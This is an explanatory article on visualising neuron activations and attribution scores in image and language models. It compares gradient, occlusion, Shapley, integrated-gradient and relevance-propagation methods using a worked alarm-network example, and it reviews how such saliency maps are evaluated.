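# Visualising Neuron Activations and Attribution Scores to Explain Neural Network Decisions

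## Neurons, activations and attribution scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into scores for the possible outputs, such as the names of objects or the words that could come next. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every step from input to output, but a list of several billion multiplications does little to explain why the network labelled a photograph of a husky "wolf".

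To explain a network's decision, researchers often start from activations and attribution scores. Activations record how strongly the units inside the network respond to an input. Attribution scores estimate how much each part of the input, or each unit inside the network, contributed to one chosen output. Both are easy to draw. A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence by their attribution scores, and the same kind of colouring can show where in an image or a text a single unit was active. The two kinds of picture can look identical, so it is important to be precise about what each number measures.

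### Neurons and layers

A neuron is a hidden unit of a network, meaning that it sits between the input and the output. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The simplest nonlinear function in common use is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same numbers, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

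A network with two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an alarm has two detectors, x1 and x2, and each gives 1 when it senses smoke and 0 when it does not. The network is

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

and the alarm sounds when y is 1. Working from the inputs to the output in this way is a forward pass. When both detectors go off, the first neuron's sum is 2 and the second's is 2 − 1 = 1. ReLU leaves both alone, so h = (2, 1) and y = 2 − 1 = 1.

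| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The network sounds the alarm if at least one detector goes off. The neuron h1 counts the detectors that go off. The neuron h2 stays at zero unless both do, and then it cancels the excess, so y rises with x1 + x2 until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. This neuron enters the output with a minus sign, but someone who saw only its activations would probably guess that it helps set off the alarm, because it is active only when the evidence of smoke is strongest. Even in this simple network, standard attribution methods differ in how much credit they give each detector for y = 1 at (1, 1).

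### Where the neurons are

In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, a neuron has weights for a small patch of the image, and the network applies those same weights at every position. This produces a grid of activations called a channel. If the weights detect a left-facing curve, the grid has high numbers wherever the image contains one, and drawing the grid as a small picture shows where those curves are. In image networks, "neuron" usually means the whole channel. A neuron with a 14 by 14 grid has 196 activations for a single image, so a single number reported for it is the maximum or average of those activations.

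Language models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a residual stream: a running sum that begins as a representation of the token itself and to which every layer adds its output. Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each token separately, and the neurons of a transformer are the hidden units inside these blocks. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

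r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is what the attention layer adds and m(i) is what the MLP block adds. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities.

The term m(i) is the sum of the contributions of individual neurons. Each neuron has an output vector, a direction that stays fixed after training. On each token, the neuron multiplies this vector by its activation, which depends on the text, and adds the result to the stream. For example, if the output vector is (0.5, −1) and the activation is 2, the neuron adds (1, −2). In the alarm network, the output vectors are single numbers, +1 for h1 and −1 for h2.

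Ignoring the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues point out that neuron activations in the last MLP block affect the logits linearly. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the final matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. The effects of earlier neurons are harder to determine because every later layer also receives their output. A neuron near the start of the model may have almost no direct effect on any logit but still matter a great deal through other neurons that depend on it.

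Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a 95-token passage produces about 43.6 million activations. Nobody can look through that many, which is one reason to use scores that identify the few worth examining.

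### Gated neurons and their two poles

The ReLU neuron has one set of input weights. Neurons in most recent language models have two, which go by the names "gate" and "up", and the activation is a product:

activation = SiLU(gate·x) × (up·x)

Here x is the residual stream vector that enters the block, and gate·x is the sum of its entries weighted by the gate weights. SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smoothed version of ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for very negative z, with a minimum of about −0.28 in between.

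The second factor, up·x, passes through no such function and can take any sign. That makes four cases:

| gate·x | up·x | SiLU(gate·x) | activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or leave it out, while a gated neuron can also subtract it, with equal strength. A gated neuron's activation can therefore be positive or negative, and the inputs that make it strongly positive need not resemble those that make it strongly negative.

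Choi and colleagues separately collected the passages with the most positive and most negative activations for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and in some cases the two sets were related. One neuron had its most negative activations on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and the Strait of Juan de Fuca, all in or beside the Pacific Northwest. Its most positive activations were on passages mentioning beers from the east coast, the eastern Sierra and a time stamp at −0500, which is US Eastern time in winter. The researchers labelled the neuron "West/East coast", a contrast that averaging the two sets would have hidden. The eastern Sierra is in California, however, so the positive activations may have more to do with the word "eastern" than with the coast.

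Splitting a neuron into poles may still be too coarse, because each pole mixes two rows of the table. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) sort examples by all four sign combinations in *GLUScope*, their tool for inspecting gated neurons, and find that the combinations can have quite different functions. When the gate sum is negative, SiLU keeps the first factor small, so a tool that keeps only the largest positive and negative activations will tend to miss these cases.

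### Why single neurons are a natural place to look

Mathematically, a list of activations is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. One could describe the same point with rotated axes, so it is fair to ask why anybody should study single neurons rather than any of the infinitely many other directions.

There is no theoretical reason to prefer the residual stream's coordinate axes to other directions. Every layer takes in the stream through one weight matrix and adds its result through another. Rotating the stream and adjusting all of those matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, although each coordinate would then hold a different mixture of the original ones.

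In the hidden layer of an MLP block, however, rotating the axes changes what the network computes, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have sums of (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages features (the properties of the input that a network represents) to line up with them.

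The same paper reports, however, that transformer neurons were hard to interpret in practice, apart from some neurons about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire for one visual feature, such as the colour red, but many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

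There is still experimental support for the idea. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that could reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs while every other component was held at its average value. The set was about 100 times smaller when the components were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP block's output, which carries the same information after the output vectors have mixed it together. The researchers suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The hidden layer is also wider than the residual stream, which is a separate reason to expect cleaner units.

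The theory also needs correcting for the residual stream, because its coordinates do have some special significance in trained models. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalises its updates one dimension at a time, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. Neurons and stream coordinates therefore differ only in degree, though the difference seems to be large.

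### Three questions about one neuron

A visualisation of a neuron may show what makes it fire, what it adds to the output, or whether it mattered to a particular decision. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

A neuron's output vector can be a good guide to what the neuron adds but a poor guide to when it adds it, as one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, shows. Gerstner and Schütze knew from the weights that its output vector points towards the token "again", while its gate and up weights both point away from it. Since the two sets of input weights are so similar, the gate and up sums should usually have the same sign, making the activation positive. But 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate sum and a negative up sum, so the neuron was usually making "again" less likely. The strongest of these activations came before adverbs such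 as "meanwhile" and "instead". Only the cases where both sums were negative, about 17% of the total, showed the hoped-for pattern, with the largest activations where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, for instance after "once".

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, relates what a neuron detects to what it adds by measuring the angle between its input weights and its output vector. If the two line up, the neuron strengthens or weakens what it detects, whereas if they are at right angles, it adds something different. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed neurons whose output points almost opposite to their input, and suspected that these delete information from the residual stream.

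Neither the inputs nor the output vector is enough to answer the third question. A neuron may fire strongly for "Paris" when the "Paris" logit is already so far ahead that the model would choose it without the neuron, while a weak activation may tip a close decision. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in a Qwen language model have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Choi and colleagues found neurons with high attribution scores whose activations were nowhere near the top of their range. Both can be true, because the first finding describes most of a neuron's influence, and a particular decision may be an exception.

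The direct way to test how a neuron affects the output is to change its activation. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, or with its average, to see what changes. Patching replaces it with the same neuron's activation on a different input. Steering raises or lowers activations to change what the model does.

Testing 43.6 million activations one at a time would take 43.6 million runs of the model, so in practice people estimate the effects with attribution scores and use interventions to check them. An attribution score depends on two choices that visualisations rarely show. The first is which output to explain. For a sentence that begins "The parents", Arora and colleagues score the gap between the logits of the plural and singular verbs, rather than the logit of "are" alone. The second is the baseline, the reference value against which a contribution is measured. In one experiment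 they use each neuron's activation on "The parent" as the baseline, and in another they use zero. A neuron that responds equally to "The parent" and "The parents" scores exactly zero against the first baseline, however active it is, but can rank near the top when the baseline is zero.

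## Scoring which parts of the input mattered

A heat map begins as a list of numbers, one for each pixel or token. One basic way to get them is to change part of the input and run the network again. The other is to work backwards from the output through the weights, which scores the whole input in a single pass but only estimates what a real change would do. Researchers developed most of the standard methods between 2013 and 2017, mainly for convolutional image classifiers, and later adapted them to transformers.

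The alarm network is a useful test case because the right answer seems obvious. When both detectors go off, the output is 1, but the two simplest methods give each detector zero credit. Each should presumably get half, since the detectors play identical roles.

### The plain gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make some of the earliest heat maps for large image classifiers. The computer runs the image forward through the network, then places a signal of 1 at the logit of the chosen class and 0 at every other logit. It sends this signal back layer by layer, multiplying it by the weights. A ReLU neuron passes the signal on if it was active and blocks it if not. Each pixel gets three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and the largest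 absolute value sets the pixel's brightness in the heat map. Using the logit rather than the probability matters because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

The gradient can serve as a score because any smooth function looks like a straight line from close up. Near the image being explained, the logit is roughly w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the gradient. A large score therefore means that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. It doesn't measure how much the pixel contributed to the logit.

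In the alarm network at (1, 1), both neurons are active. A signal of +1 comes back through h1 and a signal of −1 through h2, so each detector receives 1 − 1 = 0. The output has reached its maximum, so a small change to either detector doesn't affect it. This is called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a network that computes the same function as the alarm. Saturation also occurs in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a photograph fades in from black. The logit of the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the finished photograph doesn't reflect most of the rise.

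A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. In a linear model this gives exactly what each input adds to the output. In the alarm network it gives 1 × 0 = 0, so it doesn't help with saturation.

### Cleaner pictures from gradients

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of it was meaningless, because the gradient at a single pixel could change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to make n copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the gradient maps M:

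SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged this by eye, though, and acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really be central to the decision, in which case smoothing would hide that. Averaging also doesn't fix saturation. With 20% noise, only about 2 in 10,000 noisy copies of (1, 1) land where the alarm's output still slopes.

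Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass instead. A ReLU neuron still blocks the signal if it was inactive, but now also blocks it if the signal arriving from above is negative. In the alarm network this discards the −1 that comes back through h2, so each detector scores 1, for a total of 2 when the output is 1. If the network is rewritten as y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), it gives the same output for every reading the detectors can produce, but both scores drop to 0. The scores therefore depend on how the network is wired as well as on what it computes.

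Its maps became popular for their sharp outlines, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in a picture containing both animals. That is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

Grad-CAM, their own method, gives up fine detail in order to separate the classes. It works on the channels of the last convolutional layer, where A(k) is the grid of activations in channel k:

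weight(k) = average of the gradient of the logit over all positions in A(k)

map = ReLU( Σ weight(k) × A(k) )

Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, while another has an activation of 3 in the top right corner and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 on the left and −3 on the right. Grad-CAM's final ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the user sees the evidence for the class but not the evidence against it. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. Grad-CAM also assumes that a position in the last layer corresponds to the same position in the image, which is doubtful in networks that mix information across the whole image.

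### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion scores parts of an image without using gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering one portion of the image at a time and recording how the classifier's output changes. The user has to choose the patch's size, how far it moves each time and its fill colour. A 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image needs 27 × 27 = 729 runs of the network.

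In the alarm network, removing detector 1 changes the input from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The output stays at 1, so detector 1 scores 0. Detector 2 also scores 0, even though removing both would silence the alarm. This problem arises because the detectors are redundant, so either one can trigger the alarm without the other.

The alarm has both saturation and redundancy, which makes them easy to confuse. A network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has only saturation. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, but changing x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removing the input correctly shows that it mattered. Removing inputs one at a time fails only when another input can compensate for the one removed.

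Shapley values handle this by removing inputs in every possible combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and there are n inputs, the score of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. An equivalent recipe is to add the inputs one at a time in a random order, note how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over all orders. If detector 1 comes first, it raises the alarm's output from 0 to 1 and detector 2 adds nothing. In the opposite order detector 2 gets the 1. The average is 0.5 each.

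Testing every combination of n inputs takes 2ⁿ runs. That is only four for two detectors, but too many for images and long texts, so people sample some of the combinations or use approximations. LIME, a related method, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many randomly altered copies of the input. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the network's output when that mask is applied to the input.

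### Integrated gradients and the axioms

Integrated gradients gets round saturation while still using gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start at a baseline x′, move in a straight line to the actual input x, and add up the gradients along the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

In the alarm network, the path from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points (α, α). The output rises until α = 0.5, where the two readings add up to 1, and then stays flat. Each detector's gradient is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in the detector's reading, 1 − 0, gives each detector a score of 0.5.

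In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m points. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two fall on the slope, and each detector scores 0.4. The scores add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so more points are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum this way and found that 20 to 300 points were enough in most cases, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

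They turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. The main ones are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Completeness implies this.
- Dummy: a feature that the function never uses gets zero.
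- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal values, in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the single-input network shows. Integrated gradients satisfies all six, and the original paper presents it as the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers had found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves new versions from different sets of axioms.

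Even with the proofs repaired, methods that satisfy the axioms can disagree, because averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can satisfy them too. For example, for the function min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, since x1 is the smaller value along the whole path and raising x2 alone would change nothing. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, since the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

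### What the baseline commits the user to

Both methods gave the expected answer for the alarm, but only because the baseline was (0, 0). The same calculation for the other possible readings gives the following scores, which are identical for integrated gradients and Shapley values:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
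| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With (1, 0) as the baseline, detector 1 scores zero because its value never changes, and detector 2 scores zero because the alarm was already sounding. Both (0, 0) and (1, 0) are valid baselines. The scores from (0, 0) explain why the alarm is sounding rather than silent, while the scores from (1, 0) show that the change in detector 2 had no effect. Readers of a heat map without a stated baseline have to guess which comparison it shows.

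For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, chosen because it contains no objects. The formula multiplies by x(i) − x′(i), so black pixels score exactly zero, even if they make up the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with a killer whale whose black parts are not highlighted. The article also gives the example of a hypothetical medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. With the conventional baseline of zero, a blood sugar reading of zero would score zero, even though it would be fatal.

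The alternatives also have drawbacks. Using a blurred copy of the photograph gives higher scores to edges and fine texture, because blurring barely changes smooth areas. Using the image most different from the original avoids matching colours, but that image contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. Random noise can match some pixels by accident. Averaging over many baselines reduces that problem, but the user must choose which baselines to average, and the scores only account for the difference from the average output. In the table, the scores add up to 0.25 because the alarm's average output was 0.75.

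Choosing a baseline for Shapley values means deciding what counts as an absent input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the popular SHAP version, argues that Shapley values are the unique solution for a class of attribution methods. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that there are many ways to remove a feature and that each leads to a different solution. One can take the missing value from a fixed baseline, draw it at random from the data, or draw it only from examples that match the features still present.

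Restricting the draw to matching examples keeps the inputs realistic, but it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the function is y², which doesn't depend on x. At (5, 5), the output is about 22.5 above average, and x receives half of that, 11.25, because x = 5 occurs in the data only together with y = 5. Someone checking a loan model for discrimination could wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature it doesn't. Fixed and random baselines avoid this, but they can feed the network combinations unlike any in its training data. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which is to fill in missing values according to the causal structure of the data, but this requires knowing that structure.

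### Dividing up the output layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, sends back the value of the output itself and divides it among the neurons below according to what each contributed. In the form that Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe for language models, the relevance R of a lower neuron i is

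R(i) = Σ [ z(i) × w(i, j) / z(j) ] × R(j)

Here z(i) is the activation of neuron i, w(i, j) is its weight into neuron j, and z(j) is the total input to j. A small constant, omitted from the formula, keeps the denominator away from zero.

In the alarm network at (1, 1), the output is 2 − 1 = 1, so h1 receives a relevance of 2 and h2 receives −1. h1's relevance splits evenly, giving +1 to each detector. The sum at h2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so its relevance of −1 gives −1 to each detector and +1 to the bias. Each detector ends with 0 and the bias with 1. These scores sum to the output, but all the credit goes to the bias, which is the same for every input. The scores match gradient × input, and Shrikumar and colleagues cite proofs that scores from the original LRP rules always do, up to a scaling factor and apart from the stabilising constant.

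DeepLIFT, their alternative, passes back changes relative to a reference input. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the sum at h2 from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and its activation from 0 to 1. The ratio of the activation change to the sum change is 0.5, so each detector gets +1 through h1 and −0.5 through h2, for a total of 0.5. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, both DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

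LRP needed new rules for transformers because an attention layer multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. The weights determine how much the layer takes from each token, and the values are what it takes. Early adaptations of LRP treated the weights as constants. AttnLRP, a 2024 variant, splits the relevance equally between weights and values, then traces the weights' share back through the calculation that produced them. A token can therefore receive relevance for directing attention towards another token as well as for its own content.

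### From pixels to tokens

A token can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so gradient methods for text work on the vector that represents each token when it enters the model. They produce one number per coordinate, and the user has to combine these into a score for the token. Suppose a token's vector is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3). Adding up the absolute gradients gives 3.5. Gradient × input multiplies each coordinate by its gradient and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −2. Depending on the method, a heat map could show the same token as very important or as evidence against the output.

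For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the baseline. No real token has this vector, but they justify the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they need, the scores highlighted sensible cues such as "how many", but also showed that the model used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

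Occlusion is easier to adapt to language models, since it involves deleting or replacing a token and running the model again. Because it needs no access to the weights, it is one of the few options for commercial models with private weights, provided that the developers expose the output token probabilities.

A language model produces a new set of logits for every token it writes, so one answer can have hundreds of heat maps. Arras and colleagues score the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs, the same kind of target that Arora and colleagues used for "The parents". This leaves out whatever only made a verb likely, whether singular or plural. When a model writes out its reasoning, the prompt may affect the answer only through the intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the answer back to the prompt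 through the text generated in between. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this method beat scoring the prompt directly in all 40 tests on two datasets, by 11% on average.

The older methods are still in everyday use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses six language models to compare its approach with gradient × input, LIME, occlusion, a replacement method called ReAgent, and gradient SHAP, which resembles integrated gradients averaged over random baselines.

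### What comparisons found in 2025 and 2026

Arras and colleagues built a test from real sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. For the cases each model got right, they checked whether one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. The table gives the share of successes. ALTI-Logit is another method that divides up the logit, but it does not trace the contributions of the MLP blocks back to the input.

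| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

The plain gradient tied for the best result on BERT, a language model from 2018, but was barely better than chance on Llama 3.2. The researchers could not explain why the ranking changes so much between models with similar components. They left out integrated gradients and SmoothGrad because both have settings that nobody can tune without already knowing the right answer. The test also depends on the model having used the subject to pick the right verb, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

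Attribution methods seem to have more trouble when the evidence is spread over many words. On film reviews, where sentiment is often spread this way, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that every competing method got much worse on Llama-3.1-8B. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients picked out explicit slurs in hateful posts but missed words that mattered through context. Each paper promotes its own method, which is a reason to look for such failures, but the two report similar failures on different kinds of text. Some of the disagreement between maps may also be legitimate. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that some methods mark a compact set of tokens that is enough to support the output, while others mark the evidence more broadly. In the alarm example, a map showing one detector would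 be right in the first sense, and a map showing both would be right in the second.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) tested 13 methods on eight vision networks, one convolutional and seven using some form of transformer. It ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box drawn around the object. The rankings from two networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Grad-CAM succeeded on 98% of images with the convolutional ResNet-50 but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, which uses a "linear" form of attention that needs less computation. A random pixel would succeed about 60% of the time, because the boxes are large and central. A stricter measure was the share of the total score that fell within the object's exact outline. None of the six methods checked this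 way exceeded 60% on any network, compared with 18% for a random map. Grad-CAM still looks like a reasonable default for many vision models, but a method's good results on ResNet-50 are weak evidence that it will work well on a different design.

The methods differ more in running time than in quality. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, LIME 1.5 seconds, integrated gradients half a second and Grad-CAM 27 milliseconds. Small differences among the fast methods are probably not meaningful, because SmoothGrad was measurably faster than a single gradient even though it averages many gradients.

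### How display choices change the picture

The same scores can produce very different pictures, depending on how they are converted to colours. The first step is to combine each pixel's scores for the three colour channels. If a pixel scores 0.5 for red, −0.4 for green and −0.1 for blue, taking the largest absolute value makes it bright, while adding the three scores gives zero and makes it black.

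Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of everyday photographs by taking absolute values of the gradients, possibly because the sign depends on the background. A dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. It was also informative in a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Absolute values would have hidden this difference by highlighting the whole lesion.

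A few pixels usually score far higher than the rest. If one pixel scores 100 and no other exceeds 5, the others appear at 5% brightness or less, and the map looks almost black. The usual remedy is to clip scores at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 500 or so pixels in a 224×224 image the same maximum colour. This makes the map readable but hides whether one of those pixels dominated. *Playing the network backward* (2026) clips positive and negative scores separately, each at its own 99th percentile. If those percentiles are 1 and −0.1, a pixel at −0.1 looks as intense as one at +1, so weak evidence against a decision seems to balance strong evidence for it.

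Scaling each map to its own maximum makes a map of tiny scores look as vivid as one of large scores, so brightness cannot show that the network had more evidence in one photograph than in another. A shared scale, or totals printed beside the maps, would fix this.

Multiplying the scores by the photograph makes a map look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the scores have none, and that black pixels vanish from the map if black is stored as 0. Enlarging a coarse map also makes it look more precise than it is. Many of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested end in a 7 by 7 grid, so each Grad-CAM score covers 32 by 32 pixels. Smooth interpolation blends these blocks into a smooth shape that appears to follow the object, whereas plain squares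 would show how little detail there is.

Even the colours have no fixed meaning. In the paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, red marks positive scores in the question examples and negative scores in the retina image.

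## Testing whether a heat map reflects the model

A heat map is faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not it looks plausible to people. Nobody can judge this by eye. If a network recognises a bird by the branch it sits on, a faithful map highlights the branch rather than the bird. Photographs come with no correct map to compare against, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, because the correct map depends on the network's reasoning, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work, which can rule out a method but can't show that another one is right.

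### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and drew a new map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

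The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from the two failed methods barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use a trained network.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible however much the weights are randomised. A user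 who displays only absolute values could easily mistake that shape for an explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. In a picture of a single digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. They built tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. However, their evidence is example maps rather than measured similarities, and on ordinary photographs,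 guided backpropagation's map for a trained network still looks like its map for a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. A common measure of how alike two maps are, structural similarity, compares them patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ(AB) + C) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C)

where σ(AB) is the covariance of the two maps, σ(A)² and σ(B)² are their variances, and C is a constant. Random noise has a covariance of zero, which makes this factor very small. A method that drew pure noise would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

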